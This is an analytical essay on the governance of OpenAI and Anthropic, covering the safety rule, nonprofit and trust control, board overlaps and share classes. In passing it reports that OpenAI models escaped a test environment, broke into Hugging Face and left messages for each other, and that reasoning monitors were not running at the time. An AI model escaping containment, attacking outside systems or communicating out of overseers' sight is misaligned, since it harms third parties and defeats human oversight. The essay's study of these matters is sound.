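Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. Supplying a model to an army is a form of deployment, so the technical safeguards on that model should fall under the mission-only rule even on the narrow reading. It is less clear whether the rule covers the decision to have the Pentagon as a customer, which OpenAI could call a commercial or political question. But if the model may help to select targets, it is hard to separate the choice of customer from the safety of the people affected. This matters in practice because directors may count the contract's revenue when they balance interests, but not when they must consider only the mission.

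#### Spending on monitoring

There is a much stronger case that the rule covers monitoring, because monitoring is one of the safety processes the agreement mentions. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on those tests. If the directors had rejected such monitoring to save computing power for products, they would have broken the rule. They might not have broken it if they had moved the computing power to other safety work, since they would still have been choosing between ways of serving the mission. The rule limits the reasons directors may use but lets them decide the size of the budget.

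#### The pace of training

The Hugging Face incident is evidence that safety questions begin before a model is ready for customers. The trouble began about two months before that point, with models in training that found a way onto the internet. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

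Whether to resume after a known failure seems to be a safety issue on any sensible reading. It is less clear that how many chips to buy for next year's training is one, although that also affects how much time the company will have to study each model. The rule is also hard to apply to this incident because it binds directors, but employees decided to carry on, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier failures. A duty on the board will not change such decisions unless the board sets rules for staff about when to stop and when to report.

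#### A business plan that forces later releases

Suppose the directors borrow $50 billion for data centres, and the company can repay it only by releasing a stronger model every six months. No dangerous model exists when they approve the loan, so they may treat it as a financial decision and balance the three interests. A year later a model needs more testing, and the directors may consider only the mission. But a delay could now bankrupt the company, which would plausibly harm the mission too, so the directors mostly settled the safety question when they approved the loan.

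OpenAI has already made a financial commitment that limited a later decision about governance. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* recounts that investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit company. The following May, OpenAI's lawyers cited investors' conditions as one reason for restructuring. To avoid similar limits in future, OpenAI could treat any commitment that would make a later delay unaffordable as a safety issue when the directors sign it. The wording of the rule allows this interpretation but doesn't require it.

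Lobbying raises a similar problem, because a company that weakens a safety law may affect other companies' models as well as its own. Not For Private Gain regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

An open phrase can cover cases that the writers of a list would not foresee. A definition written in 2024 would probably not have included models that leave messages for each other on an improvised message board, as OpenAI's did in 2026. The attorneys general could keep the phrase open and still ask OpenAI how it has classified its decisions so far.

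### OpenAI's case and its critics' reply

OpenAI's lawyers argued for a PBC in a May 2025 letter, before the mission-only rule existed, so they defended the duty to balance and did not discuss the exception for safety. They pointed to the rising cost of computing. GPT-3, released in 2020, needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had turned OpenAI down because its old structure did not offer ordinary shares. The lawyers said a PBC would give investors "a recognizable capital structure" and directors who had to consider their interests, while the foundation's control would keep the company faithful to its mission.

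The argument for the exception came from Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who wanted OpenAI's "public safety mission" to come first and not be diluted by the company's financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Together, the two arguments make a reasonable case for a compromise that gives investors a fairly normal company for most purposes but gives the public a stricter duty where a mistake could be most dangerous.

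In its reply to the May plan, Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that control by a nonprofit cannot make up for a weaker duty. A director elected by the foundation has the same duty to balance as one elected by investors. The foundation can dismiss a director who puts profit first in a hard case, but the successor will face the same facts under the same duty and might have to make the same choice. Not For Private Gain therefore asked for a primary duty to the mission and the Charter on every subject. The for-profit subsidiary's operating agreement already put the duty to the mission and the Charter before "any obligation to generate a profit".

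*Drakes Landing* weakens part of this argument. PBC directors have so much freedom that the successor would rarely have to choose profit, so the foundation could replace a director and lawfully get a different decision. The objection remains that the duty to balance would rarely require anyone to choose the mission either. The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits* makes a similar point about OpenAI's decisions outside safety, where much depends on how directors balance these interests in practice.

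OpenAI says on its website that the public benefit corporation (PBC) form ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together". They often will, but when they don't, the form allows directors to put either one first.

### The word "safely"

Ebrahim, the Tufts University scholar who noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from its mission, compared the mission statements in its tax filings. In the filing for 2022, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and in the filing for 2024 it was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI also dropped the phrase about financial return and replaced "build" with "ensure". The change of verb is arguably an improvement, because OpenAI can ensure a good outcome by helping someone else build AGI.

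Ebrahim concludes that OpenAI now prioritises profit over safety. He also expects it to be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission explicitly mentions it.

The new wording in the tax filing probably had no legal effect of its own, because the directors' duty follows the purpose in the certificate of incorporation. The agreement with California keeps the mission "as currently codified" there. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quoted that purpose in April 2025, months before OpenAI submitted its filing for 2024, and the wording it quoted already matched the new mission statement. OpenAI thus changed its public description to match the binding one. An attorney general could perhaps still use the older filings as evidence of what OpenAI had led the public to expect.

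The loss of the word "safe" matters more. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which applied to every investor and employee, gave the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". OpenAI Group replaced that subsidiary in October 2025 and adopted the foundation's mission, which omits the word. Safety had been a precondition, but under the new wording it is one contribution to humanity's benefit, and directors could weigh it against others, such as medical treatments that arrive sooner. The mission-only rule applies to decisions about "safety and security", but directors have to make those decisions by a mission that does not say how much safety to require.

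Still, directors could not easily claim that safety is irrelevant to the mission. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI, and Delaware's attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI Group also had to adopt the Charter, which lists long-term safety among its principles. The Charter creates weaker obligations than the certificate. Not For Private Gain notes that the Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate, which it is not.

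OpenAI Group will find it harder to change the binding mission in its certificate unnoticed. It needs the foundation's written approval to amend that text, and the foundation must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before agreeing. Neither requirement applies to a mission statement in a tax filing.

### Anthropic's purpose and its duty to balance

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. "Responsibly" has some of the meaning that "safely" had for OpenAI, because it extends the purpose to how Anthropic builds AI as well as who benefits. Under section 365, though, Anthropic's directors must balance this purpose with two other interests. The directors whom Anthropic's trust elects have the same duty.

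If Anthropic faced the release decision above, its directors could release the model the same day or wait for better evidence, even if they expected waiting to cost stockholders $3 billion. A stockholder who challenged either choice would have to show that the directors were badly informed, had a conflict of interest, or made a decision no sensible person would approve.

Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. A record that directors had considered the revenue the company would lose by delaying a model would help to show that they had done their duty at Anthropic, but could be evidence of a breach at OpenAI Group.

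## Control by a nonprofit parent: OpenAI

A duty to put the mission first achieves little if people who care more about profit choose the directors. Control of a company is the power to appoint and remove those who make its decisions. Ownership is a claim on the company's value. Influence is the ability to sway its decisions without the right to make them, for example by threatening to withdraw money. The largest stockholder of an ordinary company often has all three, but OpenAI's structure separates them. When the restructuring closed in October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation owned 26%, according to OpenAI. Only the Foundation could appoint OpenAI Group's directors.

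### From running the company to choosing its directors

Under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit's board governed the for-profit subsidiary directly, with no second board in between. The nonprofit's directors chose the chief executive and made the final decisions on products, contracts and research. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary. Directors with a stake could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

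The nonprofit also kept control of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* therefore listed who decides when AGI has arrived among the things a new structure could affect.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The plan would have let a new public benefit corporation "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would have owned shares in the corporation, but with no more say than any other minority stockholder, and would have hired its own staff to fund work in health care, education and science.

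OpenAI abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025. It announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it reached after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The announcement did not settle what control would consist of. A public benefit corporation has its own board, and a parent that chooses this board has less power than one that runs the business itself.

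The details came out in October 2025, more than a year after the Delaware Department of Justice began its review. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states.

| Power | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the business | Nonprofit's board | Company's board | Company's board, subject to the Foundation's committee on safety and security |
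| Appointing the company's directors | No separate board to appoint | Stockholders | Foundation alone |
| Removing them | No separate board to remove | Stockholders | Foundation, or stockholders by a two-thirds vote |
| Deciding what happens to AGI | Nonprofit | Not mentioned | No separate right for the Foundation |

Taylor described the result as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. That may be true, since most rivals have little governance of this kind. But the nonprofit has lost direct control of most decisions and its special right over AGI, both of which it had under OpenAI's 2019 structure.

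### What the Class N shares allow

The Foundation's control rests on a class of shares called Class N common stock. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the right to remove them. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also lists six things that the Group cannot do without the Foundation's written approval while the Foundation holds Class N stock:

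- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for certain issues of Class B stock;
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

Most of these approvals protect the Foundation's control of the company. They do not cover the annual budget, a contract with an army, or a large loan such as the $50 billion data-centre loan imagined earlier. The Foundation could replace the directors, but the company might already have signed the loan by then.

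The other stockholders can also remove directors, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carries one vote on a removal and everyone votes, the Foundation has 26% of the votes and the others have 74%. Removing a director over the Foundation's opposition takes 66.7% of all votes, or about nine in ten of the others' votes. Microsoft could defeat the attempt by siding with the Foundation. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, the others would need only about 78% of their votes.

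Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so stockholders cannot put their own candidate on the board. They can still remove a director who has cost them money, and a director who expects this may hesitate to vote for a delay.

The Foundation's board can also choose to give up the Class N shares. OpenAI may sell shares to the public in 2027, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that the Class N powers would survive the sale. Nothing in the agreement ends those powers when the company goes public. But a company preparing to go public has an obvious reason to want simpler voting rights, and the people who could agree to simplify them sit on both boards.

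The settlement also requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The Group's board decides which directors qualify. The 2019 rule was narrower and easier to check because it depended on whether a director had money in the subsidiary.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

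In November 2023 the nonprofit still had all of its 2019 powers. Four of its six board members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner, voted to dismiss Altman. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. They did not legally need anyone else's consent. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and its executives learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

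The directors' opponents had little legal power, but OpenAI could hardly operate without them. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Brockman and was ready to hire their colleagues. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so the staff could have continued similar work there.

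Investors could also apply pressure through a planned share sale. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many employees admired him and also stood to lose a lot of money, so we cannot tell from their signatures which reason mattered more to them.

If the directors had refused to give in, they would have kept legal control of a company with few staff, while the people they had tried to govern worked for Microsoft, where no nonprofit could dismiss them. Within five days they accepted a compromise. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat until March 2024. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, and the company agreed to an investigation.

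#### What each side concluded

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in 2024 that, in their experience, AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand profit incentives, and they wanted governments to intervene. On this view, OpenAI had given its directors about as much legal independence as a company can, but that was not enough to withstand those incentives.

OpenAI's new board drew on an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to OpenAI, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without warning the people who mattered most to the company. A defender of the structure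 can conclude that the board was right to have the power to remove Altman, but used it badly.

Investors also had reason to conclude that four directors, three of whom held no equity in OpenAI, could destroy tens of billions of dollars in value over a weekend. The conditions investors set for their funding in late 2024 are consistent with that conclusion.

WilmerHale found that the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model, which limits what the episode can show about safety. Its lesson about power still holds, because employees would have had the same shares to sell and Microsoft the same jobs to offer if the directors had dismissed Altman over a dangerous release. However, a clear public explanation backed by evidence might have kept more of the staff on the directors' side, which suggests that a board needs to prepare its case before it uses its power.

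The 2025 restructuring did not remove these pressures. Employees and investors still hold shares, and the profit on those shares is no longer capped. OpenAI has more suppliers than in 2023, which may make it less dependent on Microsoft, but each supplier and lender has its own reasons to want the company to keep growing.

### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" in 2017 for the way markets can push a company away from its owners' moral aims. Suppose a company keeps a costly promise to the public and its shares are worth $100. A bidder who intends to break the promise offers $110. A stockholder with a thousandth of the shares might be willing to give up $10 a share to have the promise kept, but her refusal to sell will almost certainly not change the outcome. She sells, and so do the others, even if most of them would have preferred that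 the company keep its promise.

A note in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), applies the idea to AI developers. It argues that commercial pressure wears down structures like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, even though they deny ordinary stockholders control. The events of November 2023 at OpenAI show how this can happen without a takeover. Like the stockholder in the example, each employee could reason that staying behind would not save the board and might leave her without a job or a chance to sell her shares. Investors can wear down a structure more slowly by making their next contribution conditional on a change to its rules.

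OpenAI's history fits the thesis fairly well. In 2019, the nonprofit ran the whole business. The 2024 plan would have removed all its control, and in 2025 it ended up with the right to choose directors and a say over safety. The company needed more capital at each stage, and nobody forced investors to give back the control that earlier donors and directors had secured.

The strongest evidence that drift is not inevitable is OpenAI's partial reversal in May 2025. Two attorneys general with no financial stake in the company could object to its plan, and OpenAI changed it. Drift may therefore be likely only where no outsider can stop it. But the reversal happened because OpenAI had begun as a charity, and a developer that had never been one would not have faced the same review.

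OpenAI would dispute the word "drift" and repeat its lawyers' argument that it needed a more conventional structure to pay for computing power. That argument is fair when applied to investors' ordinary economic rights. It is less clear why investors needed the nonprofit to give up all control, because OpenAI has raised a great deal of money since dropping that demand.

No evidence could refute the thesis if its supporters count every weakened rule as drift and every surviving rule as one that has yet to erode. A better test is whether directors use their powers when doing so costs money. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. This is some evidence against the thesis, but its strength depends on what the delays cost, which OpenAI has not published.

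### Nine people on two boards

The Foundation's power to replace the Group's directors is an independent check only to the extent that the Foundation's own directors are independent. In autumn 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the Group's board. In 2025, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the two boards were virtually identical and described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to Altman.

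Nine of the 11 members of the Foundation's board are also directors of the Group, so they would be judging their own work if the board considered whether the Group's directors had neglected the mission. Kolter and Paul Christiano, who are directors only of the Foundation, would need four of the nine to join them for a majority. Some might, since people sometimes vote to replace colleagues. But the four votes would be hardest to find if the whole Group board had made a profitable mistake, which is also when the power to replace directors matters most.

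*Not For Private Gain* also argues that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal first to the company, the Class N shares would mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Elon Musk's takeover bid. Such rights can protect a mission if the people who exercise them are committed to it, but founders often use them to entrench themselves.

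OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Two separate boards could give managers conflicting instructions, and directors who served only on the charity's board might know too little about the company to supervise it. These are real concerns, but the settlement already contains a way to inform directors without giving them a second loyalty. Kolter attends the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer and receives the information that its directors regularly receive. More of the Foundation's directors could do the same.

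The agreement with California also requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training in their different duties. The Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training together. It can help directors who have confused the two roles, but it does little for those who understand both and find that they call for opposite votes.

#### Paul Christiano's appointment

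OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring, the Foundation would have a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 the Foundation announced two new directors, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the financial company BNY, but both also joined the company's board. Christiano's appointment on 9 September fulfilled the promise about six weeks before the deadline.

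From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and worked on model evaluations for the US government. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a seat on the safety committee and made him a non-voting observer on the Group's board. The Foundation called him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

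*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) supports this description. In it, Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. A company that wanted only a compliant director would probably have picked someone else.

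The *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent. It suggested that Christiano's appointment may have been a public relations move, because it followed the uproar over the Hugging Face attack. The company's motive matters less than what Christiano can do. He has one of 11 votes on the Foundation's board and none on the Group's, so his effect will depend mostly on the safety committee and on whether colleagues listen to him.

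The appointment also limits Christiano's work for the US government. He remains an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, but will take no part there in any model evaluations or in matters that concern OpenAI. This avoids a conflict of interest, but it means he cannot help the government evaluate models from OpenAI's competitors either.

### Directors' other businesses

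Altman is the only employee on either board, so by a narrow definition of independence, OpenAI easily has the independent majority that the settlement requires. But Not For Private Gain marked this commitment as potentially unmet in September 2026, because a majority of the directors had business ties that could affect their judgement. Vélez and Vince run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that OpenAI lists among its "Frontier Partners".

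The *OpenAI Report Card* draws other examples from documents in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. About two months after the settlement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes. OpenAI was also negotiating to buy power from Helion Energy, in which Altman held a stake worth about $1.7 billion. In total, his stakes in roughly nine companies that did business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. The critics call this self-dealing. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

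These holdings do not prove that anybody chose a supplier for personal gain. OpenAI needs enormous quantities of chips and electricity, and might have signed the same contracts even if no director had owned a share. A director with such a holding can also leave the room while the others vote, but outsiders can't tell whether this happened because OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy.

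The ties also differ in how much they bear on the mission. A bank that uses ChatGPT loses very little if OpenAI delays a model by three months, so Vince's position at BNY gives him only a weak reason to oppose the delay. A large stake in a supplier such as Cerebras is more troubling. Cerebras earns more as OpenAI trains and runs more models, so its owners benefit from OpenAI's expansion, including expansion that the safety committee might want to slow. Recusal from the vote on the Cerebras contract would not remove this conflict, which arises whenever directors discuss how fast to grow.

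Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few directors who know the industry, since people who know it have usually worked or invested in it. A board unfamiliar with the business might believe whatever managers told it. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which is useful experience for a director. These are reasons to have some directors with ties, but on OpenAI's board they may be the majority.

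### Oversight without a staff

Under the settlement, the Group must supply, free of charge, the employees, research, models and other support that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the Foundation could require the Group to provide a team of engineers to check the company's safety work.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign in September 2026 that it had done so. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the restructuring, and the publicly known hires worked on grants and general operations. Inside Philanthropy reported that by mid-2026 the Foundation had a chief financial officer and a director of operations, but no executive director. The Foundation advertised more than 20 posts, and those it highlighted included heads of Alzheimer's research,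 grant operations and recruitment.

Taylor testified in court in 2026 that the public benefit corporation does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". This division makes some sense, because safety researchers need daily access to the models, and a charity with a separate laboratory would duplicate work at great expense.

However, checking safety work is a different job from doing it. A part-time director who receives a 200-page test report the week before a release needs somebody to read it closely, find what is missing and question the people who wrote it. If all these helpers work for the Group, they are reviewing their colleagues' work, and their careers depend on managers who may want the release. The Foundation has a right to borrow employees, but to solve this problem it must also be able to protect them or hire its own.

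The nonprofit can afford to hire specialists. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand but gave away about $41 million that year, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Thirty specialists would have cost $30 million a year, assuming $1 million each. The nonprofit is now one of the richest charities in the world, though most of its wealth is in OpenAI shares.

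Without such a staff, or more disclosure, even a careful outsider learns little about how the Foundation uses its powers. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments from the settlement and marked five as met. It marked another eight as "presumed compliant", mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach.

### Companies that foundations own

OpenAI's structure is unusual for an American technology company, but foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for generations. Researchers call such foundations "industrial foundations." The Carlsberg Foundation, founded in 1876, controls the Danish brewer Carlsberg. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. Its ownership share is close to the OpenAI Foundation's share of OpenAI Group.

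Economists once expected foundation-owned companies to do badly, because no owner profits personally from making managers work harder. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that those controlled by foundations performed at least as well as the rest. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues compared Danish companies under different kinds of owner. They found that foundation-owned companies changed hands less often, replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer.

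These results weaken the broadest form of the drift thesis, since some structures of this kind have survived commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that foundation ownership causes success, because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already thriving, and companies that failed are no longer there to study. The researchers also measured profits and survival, and a company can do well on both while harming people who are neither its owners nor its customers.

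In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied more than a hundred Danish companies and measured "managerial distance", roughly how separate the foundation's governance is from the company's management. Companies with more distance tended to perform better. This is a correlation, and the outcome is again economic. Still, it is some evidence against the claim that overlapping boards make for better governance, because it suggests that a foundation can supervise a company well at a greater distance than OpenAI's does.

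Danish foundations do use their power. In October 2025 the chair of Novo Nordisk and six other directors stood down after the foundation demanded more changes to the board than they would accept. The following month stockholders elected the foundation's chair to lead the company's board. In 2023 Microsoft could offer OpenAI's researchers almost everything they had at OpenAI, but nobody could offer Novo Nordisk's staff a copy of its factories and patents. The foundation also wanted a faster response to competition in obesity drugs, so other investors had less reason to resist than if it had wanted to give up sales.

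An industrial foundation usually wants its company to prosper, because the profits pay for its grants and its charter often includes a duty to look after the business. OpenAI's mission could require the Foundation to hold back OpenAI's most valuable product or help a rival, and the Danish studies contain few decisions of that kind. OpenAI also needs far more outside capital than a mature company that can fund its growth from profits. Carlsberg faced a milder version of this problem in 2007, when it wanted to raise money for a large acquisition. Its foundation dropped the requirement that it own most of the shares but kept the requirement that it hold most of the votes.

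## Control by an independent trust and by founders: Anthropic

The Carlsberg Foundation gave up its majority of the shares but kept a majority of the votes. Anthropic separates voting power from financial ownership much further. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors but owns only a single share, with no claim on the company's earnings. The seven founders, who own about a tenth of the company, decide almost everything else that goes to a stockholder vote.

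### What Anthropic set up in 2023

Anthropic's 2021 investment documents provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the design and turned the committee into a trust.

The trust has the same purpose as the company. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests every PBC must weigh. This is a weaker mandate than the trust's name suggests. A trustee who always put safety first, whatever it cost investors, would arguably exceed that purpose, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's directors must serve only OpenAI's mission.

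The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. When the trustees choose successors, they must consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive but don't have to follow them. Morley and colleagues explain that terms last one year so that trustees regularly judge each other's work. Such short terms also mean that a dissenter can lose her seat within a year if her colleagues decline to reappoint her.

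Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 10%, a trustee with no stake would lose nothing, while someone holding 100,000 shares at the offering price of $83 would lose $830,000.

The directors whom the trust elects can own shares, however, and Anthropic said in 2023 that pay in shares is one of the things that push directors towards stockholders' interests. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, has 9,410 shares in Anthropic through stock awards, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the flotation, according to Financial Express. The shares he already has are worth about $780,000, which probably doesn't sway him because he is a billionaire.

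Besides electing and removing directors, the trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the cost would clearly exceed the benefit. It must also warn the trust before certain major steps. Before the flotation, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The trustees cannot veto these steps, but the warning gives them time to press their directors to object.

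### From one seat to four

At first, the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. This number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, and Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic said it started slowly because the structure was an experiment that might need correcting. It also said that a young company works better with fewer people to consult, but that outsiders need more protection as the company's effects on them grow. Anthropic also gave its newer investors a director of their own.

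By October 2026 the board had seven seats. According to loops, the trust elected four directors, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. But one of the trust's seats had been empty since May, when Jay Kreps resigned. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders, and the chief executive could break most ties.

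The trust therefore had a right to a majority for at least four months without having one. Its four seats appear to have been full for only a few weeks, from the April appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, until Kreps's departure. Good directors can be hard to find, and nothing suggests that the company obstructed the search. But only the trustees could fill the seat, and a board on which the chief executive had the casting vote differed from what Anthropic had promised in 2023.

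### Shares and votes since the flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and the founders sold about 24 million of their own, according to the financial site Financer (2026). The table is based on Anthropic's October prospectus and Lichtenberg's (2026) account of it, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Financial Express found that a revised version of the prospectus divided power between the founders and the trust in the same way.

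| Class | Votes | Economic rights | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of votes on general matters | Full | Public investors, founders and other insiders |
| E | Certain limited matters only | None | Employees other than the founders |
| F | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | None | Founder LLC (one share) |
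| N | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google; also Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund |
| T | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) |

The trust's power and the founders' 50.1% apply to different decisions, so it would be a mistake to add them together, as *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. If a stockholder proposes a new policy on military customers, the Class F and Class A shares vote and the trust does not. When one of the trust's directors resigns, only the trust can elect a replacement. Together, the trust and the founders can choose the entire board.

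These rules block the takeover that Hart and Zingales worried about. A bidder who bought every Class A share would still have less than half of the general votes and no say over most of the directors. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

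The rules do less to limit influence. Amazon and Google have no general vote through their Class N shares, but Microsoft affected the outcome at OpenAI in 2023 without a board seat. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A company with obligations that large has to keep its suppliers and lenders content, regardless of who elects its board.

The trust is meant to make Anthropic's board more independent of management, but because it elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company". This exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules, including the one that requires an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

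### The founders' company

The Founder LLC's only purpose of public importance is to hold the Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, so any four can direct 50.1% of the general vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder.

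The founders' ordinary shares give each of them a further 1.6% of the vote. If all seven vote together, they have about 61%. Elon Musk controls more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), but he also owns about 42% of the company's cash flows. Anthropic's founders together have a smaller majority and a much smaller stake in their company, but no single founder has as much power as Musk.

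Class F also differs from the usual arrangement, in which founders' shares carry ten votes each and the founders' majority shrinks as they sell or the company issues more stock. The 50.1% stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and keep their say in the LLC. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80%. Critics of dual-class stock usually object to founders having votes but little money in the company, because such founders lose little if their decisions turn out badly. For a company with a public mission, this may be an advantage, since a founder with less at stake has less reason to choose profit. But even 2% of a founder's roughly 240 million shares was worth almost $400 million at the offering price.

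#### When founders disagree or leave

If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a merger, three oppose it and one abstains. If 70% of Class A votes are in favour, 70% of Class F votes also count in favour, and the merger gets 70% overall. The public shareholders then decide the outcome, though the founders' own shares make up more than a fifth of Class A.

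The founders' power ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. Until then, it becomes more concentrated as members leave. Directing the founders' share of the vote takes four people when there are seven members, but only two when there are three. If the last three members were the Amodeis and one colleague, the brother and sister could together control 50.1% of the vote.

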